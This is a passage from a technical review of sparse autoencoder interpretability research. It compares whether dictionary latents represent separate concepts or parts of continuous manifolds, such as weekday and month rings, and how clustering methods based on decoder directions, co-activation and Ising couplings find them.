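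Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues interpret these as combinations of simpler features. For example, a dictionary with three colour latents and three shape latents needs two active latents to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with a latent for each of the nine combinations needs only one. They also trained a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first, and it decomposed a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

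A manifold could produce the same results when latents are moved between dictionaries. Suppose a small dictionary covers a circle with four latents spaced 90 degrees apart, and a larger one adds a latent halfway between two of them. The added latent has a similarity of 0.71 with both and looks like a combination of them. If the small dictionary instead has latents for six weekdays and the larger one adds the seventh, the added latent has a similarity of 0.62 with each neighbour and counts as new. The Einstein example is harder to explain this way because its parts are different kinds of property.

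### When split features come back

Peng and colleagues use the discrete account to predict what happens as dictionaries grow. If a model contains a fixed set of one-dimensional features, splitting should be a temporary effect of having too few latents or allowing too few to be active at once. A large enough dictionary should recover both a broad feature and its narrower versions.

Their clearest example is a latent for words that start with "a", in dictionaries trained on Google's text-embedding model gemini-embedding-2. With 512 latents, one latent detected 88% to 100% of the words in each of four groups, those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best "a" latent still detected all the "ah" words but only 24% to 39% of the words in each of the other three groups, which had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, a general "a" latent detected at least 93% of each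 group, and the narrower latents existed alongside it.

The loss in the middle disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest one. They therefore suspect that having too few active latents is the main cause of splitting. This is consistent with the argument that a dictionary splits a circle when it has too few active latents, so the number of active latents alone doesn't distinguish the two accounts.

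They also searched the largest Gemini dictionary for nested pairs, in which a broad latent is usually active whenever a narrower one is, but not the other way round. They found 114,762, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns, so refinement into narrower concepts is common in this dictionary.

### Observations that separate the accounts

The two accounts make different predictions about a family of related latents.

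| Observation | Separate narrow concepts | Parts of one manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Responses within the family | Nested or mutually exclusive | Overlapping between neighbours |
| An input between two latents | No gradual handover | One fades as the other strengthens |
| The same family in another dictionary | Mostly the same latents | Latents may differ, but the arrangement stays |
| The family in a larger dictionary | Decoder vectors become less alike | Neighbouring decoder vectors become more alike |

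Researchers have found nested responses for food and letter prefixes, and overlapping responses for curve orientations and, less clearly, years. Both accounts could therefore be right about different parts of the same dictionary. None of these researchers counted the split families of each kind, so their studies don't show how common manifolds are among those families.

InceptionV1 provides the best evidence of how latents respond to inputs that fall between them, because the curve stimuli vary continuously. Bhalla and colleagues could run a similar test on language with their existing weekday prompts, which each give a day and a time. If the day latents tile a circle, the Monday latent should weaken and the Tuesday latent should strengthen as the time on Monday approaches midnight. Bhalla and colleagues do not report how the responses change with the time.

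Peng and colleagues have a related result for dates. They selected twelve month latents from their largest Gemini dictionary and recorded the latents' activations on all 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31". PCA on these activations, without any decoder vectors, recovered a manifold like the one in the full embeddings. PCA on the activations of eight colour latents did the same for 374 strongly coloured hex codes. Peng and colleagues argue that such shapes are compatible with one-dimensional features, because the shapes can arise from which features are active together, even if the features' directions have no special arrangement.

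This result is a good reason not to treat every circle in a PCA plot as a single irreducible feature. But it also suggests that the month latents overlap. If each date activated only its own month's latent, at the same strength for every month, the twelve months would be equally far apart, and nothing in those distances would lead PCA to arrange them in calendar order. Peng and colleagues chose the latents and filtered the colours by inspection, so these examples show that a few latents can trace a manifold, but not how often they do.

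Bhalla and colleagues also compared the same concepts across dictionaries using optimal transport, which matches two sets of objects so that the total distance between matched objects is smallest. Agreement was weak for decoder vectors, only slightly better for activations on random data, and strong for activations on the inputs for one concept. They conclude that the dictionaries differ in their individual latents but share the coordinates of the concept, such as position around the weekday circle. This would happen if the dictionaries tiled the same shape differently.

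However, some of the agreement follows from good reconstruction. As Bhalla and colleagues point out, activations that reconstruct the model's vectors well must preserve their geometry. Strong agreement on weekday inputs could also mean that every dictionary has the same seven day latents, as the discrete account predicts. Comparing the decoder vectors of only the latents that respond to a concept would help distinguish these cases. Temperature would suit this comparison better than weekdays, because seven separate points largely determine where a dictionary places its latents.

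Peng and colleagues found that latents were stable across dictionary sizes, and that 26% to 59% of them matched between dictionaries trained on different texts. These results may not conflict with the weak agreement between individual latents, because the studies used different methods. Peng and colleagues used only TopK autoencoders, whereas Bhalla and colleagues compared different types. Peng and colleagues also studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, instead of an intermediate layer of a language model. If manifolds cause some of the instability, latents for continuous concepts such as temperature should be less stable than those for names or prefixes. Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to persist than rare ones, but they did not compare continuous concepts with discrete ones.

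The accounts differ most on how a family changes as the dictionary grows. Going from 8 to 16 latents on a circle raises the similarity between neighbours from 0.71 to 0.92. Peng and colleagues predict that similarity falls for separate concepts, because related latents lose their shared component once the broad feature gets its own latent. They observed this for prefixes starting with "a", where the median similarity between decoder vectors fell from 0.14 with 32,768 latents to 0.01 with 131,072. But prefixes are an easy case for the discrete account, and the twelve month latents would be harder. If the months are separate features, their decoder vectors should be nearly perpendicular and span twelve dimensions. If they are parts of a ring, the vectors should lie close to a plane, or to a three-dimensional space if they also share a common component.

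## Grouping dictionary features by the directions of their decoder vectors

Decoder vectors do not depend on the input, so researchers can look for latents that belong together just by comparing the vectors' directions. Engels and colleagues based their 2024 search for multidimensional features on this idea. Later searches of this kind have mostly changed only the grouping step.

### The cluster-and-reconstruct procedure

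The procedure needs a dictionary and a large sample of activation vectors:

1. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of decoder vectors.
2. Sort the latents into clusters, so that latents with similar decoder vectors end up together.
3. Take one cluster, run the autoencoder on the whole sample, set every latent outside the cluster to zero, and decode what remains.
4. Discard the inputs on which no latent in the cluster is active.
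5. Project the remaining reconstructions onto their first few principal components.
6. Look for shapes such as circles by eye, or compute the separability and mixture indices.

Step 3 removes everything else in the activation vector. For example, the word "Tuesday" in a headline might activate latents for weekdays, capital letters and news, and step 3 keeps only the weekday part. Without step 4, a cluster that is active on 1% of tokens would have 99% of its points at the origin. Any line through the origin would then contain nearly all the points, so every cluster would score as a mixture.

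The steps after step 2 cannot correct a bad cluster. For example, if the clustering leaves out the Thursday latent, the reconstructed ring has a gap at Thursday.

### Why the latents of one feature might point the same way

Engels and colleagues argue that if just two latents spanned an irreducible two-dimensional feature, both would have to be active on almost every input that contains it. Otherwise, many points would lie on a line and the feature would be a mixture. The sparsity penalty discourages both latents from being active so often, so a large dictionary is likely to learn many latents in the feature's plane instead. Latents crowded into a plane have similar directions, so clustering should group them.

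In the simplest version of the clustering, Engels and colleagues link every pair of latents whose similarity is at least a threshold T and treat each connected set as a cluster. Latents in different clusters then have a similarity below T. The researchers conclude that the clusters span nearly perpendicular subspaces, as the multidimensional superposition hypothesis requires of separate features.

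The first part of this argument depends on how many latents the feature gets. A plane has room for six directions at least 60° apart, so six latents can share it without any two having a similarity above 0.5. The corresponding number, known as the kissing number, is 12 in three dimensions, 24 in four and 240 in eight. In the synthetic sweep by Dalili and Mahdavi, eight-dimensional features received 15 to 18 latents each, far too few to force any two to have a similarity above 0.5. If a feature has one latent for each direction along each axis, the similarities between its latents are all 0 or −1, and the clustering puts every latent in its own cluster.

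The conclusion about subspaces doesn't quite follow either, because a low similarity between latents does not guarantee a small overlap between the subspaces of their clusters. For example, three latents could lie in one plane at 0°, 50° and 115°. With a threshold of 0.5, the first two form a cluster because their similarity is 0.64. The third has a similarity of only 0.42 with its nearer neighbour, so it becomes a separate cluster, although it lies in the plane that the other two span.

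Engels and colleagues tested the procedure on the autoencoder they had trained on two circles in perpendicular planes. They used spectral clustering, which treats similarities as link strengths in a network and looks for a division that cuts as little link strength as possible. With the number of clusters set to two, it separated the latents of the two planes exactly, and the reconstructions from each cluster recovered the original circles almost perfectly. This was an easy case because the data contained only the two circles, the experimenters supplied the right number of clusters, and the autoencoder had 64 latents, enough to space them about 11° apart on each circle if all had stayed in use.

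### The searches in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues took a public dictionary of about 25,000 latents for layer 7 of GPT-2 small and divided it into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering. They looked through plots of roughly 500 of these clusters and picked out three as the most interesting: those for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century.

They also scored all 1,000 clusters automatically and ranked them by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. The days cluster ranked 9th, the years cluster 15th and the months cluster 28th. Someone reading the list from the top would therefore have found all three within 28 clusters instead of several hundred. The ranks are weaker evidence that the indices detect irreducible features in general, because Engels and colleagues had picked these clusters for looking like rings, and rings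 score well.

The months' rank also depends on the formula. In an alternative ranking, Engels and colleagues sorted the clusters separately by each index and scored each cluster by its better position. The days and years came 8th and 12th, but the months fell to 105th. At most two clusters can have the same better position, so the months cannot have been higher than 53rd on either list. They ranked well by the product because they scored reasonably well on both indices.

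Other high-ranking clusters include one for the word "such" and one for the letter "B". In both, the points group partly by the token that comes next, even when the current token is the same. Engels and colleagues suggest that clusters like these might represent the model's expectations about the text, a possibility that a later study pursued.

For Mistral 7B, they trained their own dictionaries of 65,536 latents on more than a billion tokens. Spectral clustering proved difficult at this size, so they used a simpler method on the dictionary for layer 8:

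1. Link each latent to the k latents most similar to it, with k = 2.
2. Ignore the direction of the links, so that a link in either direction counts.
3. Remove links with a similarity below 0.5.
4. Treat each connected set of latents as a cluster.

This grouping produced about 2,700 clusters, each containing 2 to 1,000 latents. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 of them and again found the features for days of the week and months of the year, but nothing else that was both interesting and clearly irreducible.

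The two Mistral rings also include related words that are not days or months. "Weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and the seasons lie among the months, with "winter" between December and January. These extra points fill some of the gaps in the rings.

### Why the circle lies in the second and third components

In GPT-2's weekday cluster, the first component is usually intensity. To see when this happens, write a weekday's reconstruction as

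t (c, cos θ, sin θ),

where t is the intensity, θ is the day's angle, and c is the length of the component that all the days share, relative to the circle's radius. At each fixed t the points form a circle, and the circle grows as t increases, so the whole shape is a cone.

If the days are equally common, the variance along the shared axis is c² Var(t), and the variance along each axis of the circle is half the average of t². If intensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these variances are c²/12 and 1/6. The shared axis is then the first principal component when c exceeds √2 (about 1.41), and the circle's two axes are the second and third.

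A shared component this long also makes all the weekday latents point in broadly the same direction. At c = √2, Monday and Tuesday have a similarity of 0.87, and even Monday and Thursday, which are nearly opposite on the circle, have a similarity of 0.37. Clustering by direction therefore finds a cone much more easily than a flat ring, so the circles it finds may not be typical of those in the model.

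### Rings, chains and centroids

On a flat ring, latents on opposite sides have a similarity of −1. A clustering method can group them only by linking them through the latents in between. This table gives the similarity between neighbours when the latents are evenly spaced.

| Latents on the ring | Flat ring | Shared component as long as the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
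| 7 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

At a threshold of 0.5, a flat ring of six or more latents forms one connected set, however dissimilar the latents on opposite sides are. The ring stays connected as a chain if one link is missing, but two missing links split it. For example, Tuesday and Wednesday would form one cluster and Friday, Saturday and Sunday another if the dictionary had no latents for Monday and Thursday.

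Real latents also contain components unrelated to the ring, such as a direction for the particular word. Suppose each of the seven weekday latents has a private component, perpendicular to everything else. On a flat ring, the cosine similarity between neighbours drops below 0.5 once this component is longer than half the radius. If the latents also share a component as long as the radius, the private component can grow to 1.1 times the radius before the similarity drops below 0.5.

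Engels and colleagues tested how much their weekday cluster in Mistral 7B depended on k and the threshold. For each combination, they found the cluster that best matched the original, measured by the number of latents in both clusters divided by the number in either. Changing k made little difference. A low threshold merged the latents into one giant cluster, and a high one left each latent on its own. Between these extremes, the weekday cluster appeared over what they describe as a reasonably stable range of thresholds.

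Following chains of neighbours can merge unrelated groups, because a single latent that resembles both a weekday and something unrelated is enough to join them. The largest Mistral cluster, with 1,000 latents, may well have formed this way. A small k limits these accidental merges but can split a group that belongs together. If every day had three nearly identical latents, the two nearest neighbours of each would be the other two latents for the same day, and with k = 2 the ring of weekdays would split into seven triplets.

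Methods that describe each cluster by its average, such as k-means, have more trouble with a flat ring. They assign each vector to the nearest centroid, but the centroid of a complete ring is the origin, which is equally far from every unit vector. Splitting the seven weekdays into arcs of three and four lowers their total squared distance to the centroids from 7 to about 4, so k-means strongly favours the split. A cluster centred on the origin also picks up unrelated latents, because a latent perpendicular to all clusters has a squared distance of 1 + R² from a centroid of length R, which is smallest when R is zero.

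If the weekday latents' decoder vectors share a component as long as the radius of their circle, their centroid has a length of 0.71, and each vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it. Centroid methods can therefore find a pronounced cone, although they may still split it into several clusters.

### Four explanations for the small yield

Engels and colleagues give four possible reasons for finding only five rings in about 2,500 inspected clusters:

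- Some high-scoring clusters may represent something that they failed to interpret.
- Most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions.
- The clustering may be too weak to find some features.
- There may not be many such features.

The number of directions that can fit in a space without any two being close together grows so quickly with dimension that clustering with a threshold suited to a circle can completely miss an eight-dimensional feature. Even if the clustering found the feature, the test covers only four planes, and the plots show only the first few components.

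Clusters with more latents than dimensions are common. When Dalili and Mahdavi grouped the latents of the GPT-2 and Mistral dictionaries by direction, the median ratio of a cluster's number of latents to its dimension under PCA was 2.18 in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral. We would expect this if many features were split, but near-duplicates of a one-dimensional latent would also raise the ratio.

For future searches, Engels and colleagues recommend more efficient hierarchical clustering and a similarity measure that also counts how often two latents are active on the same inputs.

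### Clustering by density

A single threshold cannot suit both a tight ring of twelve latents and a loose ring of six. HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, does not need one. It links points at gradually increasing distances, treats links in sparse regions as longer, and keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of distances. It labels the remaining points as noise. Because it follows links between neighbours, it can in principle trace a ring.

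Lim, Tantia and Sinem (2024) applied HDBSCAN to dictionaries for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B in *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters of the SAE Decoder*. One cluster from layer 5 of GPT-2 contains latents for the days of the week and one for "Yesterday", and PCA on their decoder vectors gave a ring like the one Engels and colleagues found. Another cluster, from the input to the first layer, has 17 latents for compass directions: four for north, four for south, three for east, five for west and one for northeast. Lim and colleagues do not describe this cluster's shape, though compass directions are an obvious candidate for a circle. At that point the model has done little more than look up a vector for each token, so the cluster may reflect the similarity of the words.

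The algorithm labelled more than 90% of the latents in every Gemma layer as noise. In GPT-2, it placed at most about 35% in clusters, and only in one layer. Lim and colleagues regard this as a reason for caution. A high share of noise is not necessarily a failure, because a latent for an isolated one-dimensional feature should have no close neighbours. But four latents that cover a plane in perpendicular and opposite directions would also count as noise, so the label does not distinguish the two cases. Lim and colleagues also got mixed results with k-means and with agglomerative clustering, which merges the closest groups step by step.

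Leask, Bussmann and Nanda (2024), in *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, traced known calendar latents through dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. The smallest dictionary had one latent for all the weekdays. The largest had ten, one for each day and three that were active on every day. In a PCA plot of the decoder vectors, single-day latents from different dictionary sizes clustered by day, and the smallest dictionary's general latent lay near the middle. The results for months were similar.

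Years were more complicated. Only the largest dictionaries had more than a few latents for single years, and most year latents covered a range or a pattern such as the start and end of decades. PCA on the single-year latents showed little order. When Leask, Bussmann and Nanda also included the latents that covered several years, the years ran anticlockwise around the plot. A latent's angle corresponded to its date, and its distance from the centre corresponded to how specific it was about time.

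They then projected latents not directly about dates onto the same plane. A latent for Saddam Hussein came before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which came before one for Donald Trump. The order was imperfect, with "medieval" and "fascism" at about the same date, and the researchers labelled only latents that they could associate with a period. Still, the result suggests that the plane represents historical time, not only the names of years. The time direction did not match any single latent or any principal component of the whole dictionary, so they had to find a suitable group of latents first.

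To test whether they could find that group without labels, they used UMAP to make a two-dimensional map designed to keep neighbours together, then clustered the points on the map with HDBSCAN. One cluster matched the single-year latents. No cluster matched weekdays or months, and most of the clusters they found had no interpretable principal components.

| Search | Dictionary | Clustering | Calendar features reported |
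|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7, about 25,000 latents | Spectral | Days, months, years |
| Engels and colleagues | Mistral 7B, layer 8, 65,536 latents | Nearest-neighbour graph | Days, months |
| Lim and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 5, about 25,000 latents | HDBSCAN | Days |
| Leask, Bussmann and Nanda | GPT-2, layer 8, 49,152 latents | UMAP, then HDBSCAN | Years |

These searches differ in layer and dictionary as well as method, so the table is not a fair comparison of the algorithms. But the clustering in the calendar study clearly failed to find weekday latents that Leask, Bussmann and Nanda knew were in the dictionaries. Finding no cluster for a concept is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the feature.

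### Fitting subspaces instead of comparing directions

One way around the problem of opposite latents is to compare each decoder vector with a subspace instead of with other vectors. The method is called k-subspace clustering, and it works like k-means with subspaces in place of centroids. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a version with these steps:

1. Choose well-spread starting directions. Pick one decoder vector, subtract from all the others the part that lies along it, pick the vector with the longest remainder, and continue.
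2. Assign each decoder vector to the subspace onto which it has the longest projection.
3. Refit each subspace to the vectors assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

A vector and its opposite have projections of equal length, so the method treats them alike. Four latents that point both ways along the two axes of a plane therefore all fit that plane perfectly. But the right plane may be impossible to identify. Suppose a dictionary covers two circles with eight latents, one for each direction along four perpendicular axes. The first circle could use axes 1 and 2 or axes 1 and 3, and the eight decoder vectors would be the same either way. No method that uses only decoder vectors can distinguish these cases. Bhalla and colleagues raise a similar objection to clustering by cosine similarity, because latents that together span a manifold's subspace may be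 nearly perpendicular.

Levinson was looking for triangles and their higher-dimensional analogues, called simplices. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to a text being a recipe, a review or an advertisement. It could represent these probabilities as a point in a triangle with one corner for each possibility. The probabilities would be the point's barycentric coordinates, the weights that produce it as an average of the corners. Earlier work had found such "belief geometries" in small transformers trained on artificial sequences whose hidden states the researchers knew.

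Levinson first tested the method on a small transformer trained on five independent artificial processes at once. K-subspace clustering grouped the latents, and a neural network called AANet then fitted a simplex to each group's reconstructed activations. Each process had a group of latents that predicted its hidden state, with R² values from 0.31 to 0.89 (mean 0.61). These figures come from the best of many settings, and a researcher working on a real model has no known answer to guide that choice.

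The main search used a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 latents for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Levinson divided it once into 512 groups and once into 768, fitted simplices with two to seven corners, and selected 13 groups of 4 to 26 latents that seemed to have at least three corners. As a control, Levinson randomly assigned the latents to groups with the same distribution of sizes. Only three of these random groups passed the same screening.

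The main test asks whether a point's barycentric coordinates predict the model's next token better than any single latent in the group does. For each of the 50 tokens whose log-probability varied most, Levinson fitted one linear model to the coordinates and one to each latent, and then compared the coordinates with the best latent. Three of the 13 groups passed on points near the corners and four on points in the interior. Two passed both, which makes five groups in all. None of the three random groups passed. (One caption lists a random group as passing on interior points, but the results and the text contradict it.)

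Three controls are too few to support the contrast of five against zero, which Levinson calls the central result. If five of the 16 groups that passed the screening also passed the later test for reasons unrelated to how they were formed, all five would be among the 13 real groups about 29% of the time. The screening itself gives better evidence. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass it, at least 13 of the 16 that passed would be real only about 1% of the time. This suggests that grouping by direction finds more low-dimensional structure than chance, but it doesn't show that the structure represents beliefs.

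The prediction test also gives the simplex an advantage, because Levinson compares a triangle's two free coordinates with a single latent. Two unrelated features that both affect the next token would pass, since two predictors can easily beat one. Latents that merely tile a region would also pass if each is informative only in its own part of the region, because a combination would then beat any one of them. Levinson intended the test to rule out such latents, on the grounds that the best one would already contain the whole signal. Comparing the simplex with all the group's latents, or with the best pair, would be more informative.

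Levinson then tried to steer the model by adding directions that pointed towards a chosen corner, and used another language model to judge whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. Eight of the 13 groups had corners distinct enough for this test. They scored between 0.118 and 0.419, while the random groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358, with the best random group scoring higher than seven of the eight real ones.

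Only one group, a set of six latents that Levinson interprets as grammatical person, had both a predictive advantage and a steering score above the random scores. The other four groups that passed the prediction test did not qualify for steering, so no other group could have passed both tests. One of the six-latent group's three corners was also so indistinct that the judge recognised only 7% of the texts near it. At each corner, a single latent accounted for at least 97% of the group's activation, and automatic descriptions of these three latents mention code, charitable donations and conversational phrases.

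A triangle with points only at its corners is a one-hot code, like the one for dog breeds, which Engels and colleagues would classify as a mixture. A filled triangle is irreducible, so the interior points matter most for telling the two apart. On those points, the grammatical-person group had a mean R² of about zero, worse than the 0.09 for its best latent.

The group with the strongest predictions performed well both in the interior of the simplex and near its corners. It has 26 latents, 19 of which contributed less than 1% of the activation at every corner, and their descriptions range from calculus to social inequality. Levinson could not label the corners reliably and acknowledges that the group may combine several overlapping distinctions instead of representing one simplex. Deciding between these possibilities would require texts whose correct position in the simplex is known, but Levinson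 had no such dataset for variables such as grammatical role or register.

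## Grouping dictionary features by when they are active

A dictionary might represent two circles with eight latents that point both ways along four perpendicular axes. Counting the tokens on which each pair of latents is active together is enough to tell which axes form each circle, while the latents' directions don't reveal this. For example, suppose each circle appears independently on 5% of tokens and the first circle uses axes 1 and 2. Of the tokens that activate a given latent on axis 1, half also activate a given latent on axis 2, but only 2.5% activate a given latent on axis 3.

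Latents that tile a feature, by contrast, are rarely active together. If seven latents each respond to a different day of the week, a token that activates the Tuesday latent does not activate the Friday one. The latents of a single feature may therefore be active together unusually often or unusually rarely, and a grouping method has to detect both patterns.

### Latents that share a token

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped latents by how often they were active on the same token. They used dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 latents for GPT-2 small and Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. For each pair of latents, they divided the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, keeps a latent that is active almost everywhere from looking related to all the others. They linked pairs whose similarity was above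 a threshold, set so that the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. Most latents had no links.

One cluster in Gemma responds to the word "of" in phrases about quantity. One of its latents is active across all these phrases, and others respond to "some of" and "all of". As the phrase changes from "many of" to "almost all of", the "some of" latent weakens and the "all of" latent strengthens. One would expect this gradual shift from latents that cover a continuous feature. However, the example is favourable, because Clarke and colleagues found it by looking through clusters for interpretable cases and sorted the phrases by hand.

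The weekday cluster, from the first layer of GPT-2, has eight latents. Seven of them each respond to a single day. The eighth is active mainly when the day's token has no space before it, although on its own it looks like a second latent for Tuesday. The seven day latents are not active together, so the method grouped them only through their links to the eighth. Similarly, the month cluster lacks a latent for May because the one in the dictionary had no links.

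A PCA plot of the weekday cluster shows the days in calendar order around a ring. Clarke and colleagues describe the plotted points as vectors of latent activations. If so, the order must come from more than which latent is active, such as weak activations, as with the month latents that Peng and colleagues plotted. If the points were reconstructions instead, the order would come from the decoder vectors.

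Another cluster in Gemma responds to the number words from "two" to "ten" but not to "one". To find out why, Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect number words and compared its direction with the decoder vectors. The latent for "one" was closer to the probe's direction than the latents in the cluster were. It was rarely active together with them, so grouping by activity missed it, though comparing directions would have found it.

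Co-occurrence fell steadily as the dictionaries grew, and the clusters became smaller. Clarke and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that most latents in a large dictionary can be interpreted one at a time. However, a dictionary that splits a feature into more separate regions would also show less co-occurrence, and more latents would need grouping.

### Latents that share a passage

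Counting co-occurrence over a longer window can instead group latents by the kind of text in which they are active. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) counted two latents as co-occurring if both were active anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B, recorded the activity of about 16,000 latents in a middle layer, and used spectral clustering to group the latents by co-occurrence. With two clusters, one contained latents for code and mathematics and the other contained latents for English text. With three, the English cluster split roughly into short messages and dialogue, and scientific papers.

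Li and colleagues call these groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. They compared five measures of co-occurrence, and the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables, best matched the geometry of the decoder vectors. Clusters based on it agreed with clusters based on cosine similarity more than shuffled labels did, by 954 standard deviations. The agreement is therefore not due to chance, but this figure doesn't measure how close it is.

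These results are mostly a warning for anyone looking for circles. Thousands of latents for code share a lobe because they are active in the same documents, not because they describe one object. The window length can even reverse the relationship between two latents. The Monday and Friday latents are never active on the same token, but both are active within a few lines of a timetable. A long window could therefore group the weekday latents with each other, but also with those for opening hours, trains and everything else in the timetable.

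### The Ising model

Bhalla and colleagues developed a method that registers both attraction and exclusion and tries to remove indirect relationships. They reduce each latent to an on/off value sᵢ, which is +1 if the latent is active on a token and −1 if it is not. They then fit an Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets and neuroscientists later applied to recordings of neurons. It gives each pattern of active and inactive latents a probability

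p(s) ∝ exp( Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ ).

The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together with the other latents held fixed, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent given the others.

This last property removes indirect correlation. Suppose a dictionary has three latents, for weekdays, months and dates in general. The date latent has a coupling of 1 with each of the other two, which have no coupling with each other, and all fields are zero. The weekday and month latents have a correlation of tanh(1)², or 0.58, only because both are coupled to the date latent. A method based on correlation would link them, but their coupling in the Ising model is zero.

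Couplings also show when latents exclude each other much better than correlations do. This table considers two latents in isolation, each active on 10,000 of 10 million tokens. By chance, they would be expected to be active together on 10 tokens.

| Tokens with both active | Correlation | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.0009 | −0.58 |

The correlation in the last row is almost zero because two rare latents are hardly ever active at the same time anyway. The coupling changes noticeably because it depends on the ratio of actual to expected coincidences.

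Computing the exact likelihood of an Ising model requires a sum over every possible on/off pattern, and 512 latents already have about 10¹⁵⁴ of them. Bhalla and colleagues instead maximise the pseudo-likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts each latent from all the others. The prediction is a logistic regression:

P(sᵢ = +1 | all others) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ))).

They require Jᵢⱼ and Jⱼᵢ to be equal and penalize large couplings. They choose the strength of the penalty with a standard criterion that balances fit against the number of links.

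Bhalla and colleagues next divide the latents into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with more total link strength inside them than expected by chance. Link strength is the absolute value of the coupling, so seven weekday latents that exclude one another can form a group without an eighth latent to connect them. They then run PCA on each group's activations and look for a spectral gap, a sharp drop in variance after the first few components, which suggests that the group has few dimensions.

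This final check suits some groups better than others. If seven latents are active one at a time, equally often and at equal strength, their activations vary equally in six directions, so there is no gap in variance after the second direction. Yet the same latents' decoder vectors might lie in a plane, and PCA on the reconstructions would then find two dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues used days and colours to compare several ways of displaying a group they had found. Projecting the model's original activation vectors onto the span of the group's decoder vectors showed the shape most faithfully, ahead of plotting the group's reconstructions or its latents' raw activations.

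### What the signs of the couplings reveal

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish capture, shattering and dilution by the average sign of the couplings in a group of latents, counting each positive coupling as +1 and each negative one as −1.

| Behaviour | A–B | B–C | A–C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All active together | + | + | + | 1 |
| Each active in its own region | − | − | − | −1 |
| Neighbours overlap, A and C do not | + | + | − | 1/3 |

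At a threshold of 0.5, the signs in these rows match capture, shattering and dilution, but the last two would also require a larger group.

In larger groups, the average depends heavily on how far the overlap extends, so the boundary between shattering and dilution is a matter of degree. Suppose twelve latents form a ring and each overlaps only with its two neighbours. Of the 66 pairs, 12 are positive and 54 are negative. The average is −0.64, which counts as shattering even though activity passes smoothly from one latent to the next. If each latent instead overlaps with three neighbours on either side, the average is 0.09 and the ring counts as diluted.

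### Results on synthetic shapes and on Llama

With a budget of about 8 to 16 active latents, the 48 synthetic shapes separated cleanly, each appearing as one block of strong couplings. With a smaller budget, several shapes shared latents and the blocks were faint. With a larger one, a single shape's latents split into several blocks. Selecting the shapes at random made the task easier, because the couplings did not have to distinguish latents of the same shape from latents of shapes that tend to appear together.

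For Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring how closely two latents are related.

| Measure | What it compares | Separation of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Directions of the decoder vectors | Failed |
| Pearson correlation | Strengths of the activations | Failed |
| Pointwise mutual information | Coincidences relative to chance | Less clean than the best two |
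| Conditional co-activation | How often one latent is active when the other is | Among the cleanest |
| Ising coupling | On/off values, given all other latents | Among the cleanest |

The test was very small, with three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Only nine of the 36 pairs of latents were within a concept. Bhalla and colleagues used labelled inputs to help choose the latents and judged the measures by whether the similarities formed visible blocks.

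The choice of latents may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If the latents came from the same greedy selection as for the restricted R², that selection favoured latents with dissimilar directions, which cosine similarity cannot group.

They argue that this happens because belonging to a manifold depends on which latents are active together, not on their directions. But Pearson correlation is also based on activity, and it failed, possibly because the latents differed in how often they were active. If one latent is active on 1% of tokens and another is active on only a hundredth of those tokens, the first is always active when the second is, but their on/off correlation is only 0.1.

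For rare latents, conditional co-activation is close to zero whether they exclude each other or are merely unrelated, so it cannot group latents that exclude one another. Since it worked here, the three latents for each concept were probably often active together. The test therefore provides little evidence about exclusion, where the Ising model should have its main advantage. The test also compared concepts that have little to do with one another, and a pair such as days and months would have been harder.

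### Searching without labels

Bhalla and colleagues then applied the whole procedure to one of their Llama dictionaries, a BatchTopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents and an average of 64 active per token. Without using labels, it found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, three of the nine concepts they had already studied. It also found a group they had not looked for, which represents uncertainty in scientific writing, such as the degree of measurement error or imprecision.

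The political bias group is a useful addition to the calendar features that searches by direction keep finding, because its variable does not correspond to a short list of words. The uncertainty group is harder to assess. Latents for "error", "approximately" and "confidence interval" would also be active in the same scientific passages, and PCA could arrange them along a scale even if the model does not represent one. Bhalla and colleagues present the group as a way to generate hypotheses. One could test whether it represents a continuous scale by using sentences that differ only in the stated margin of error. If it does, the activations should move steadily along the scale as the margin widens.

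Goodfire shows a few more shapes from the same search and calls their richness and specificity surprising. These are selected examples, so they don't show how many groups were coherent or how many known concepts the search missed.

### Features that merely occur together

Conditioning on other latents removes a correlation only if some latent accounts for it. If two latents are active in legal documents and the dictionary has no latent for legal text, the model gives them a positive coupling, as if they were directly related. Two latents also get a positive coupling when their concepts are directly associated, as weekdays and months may be in dates.

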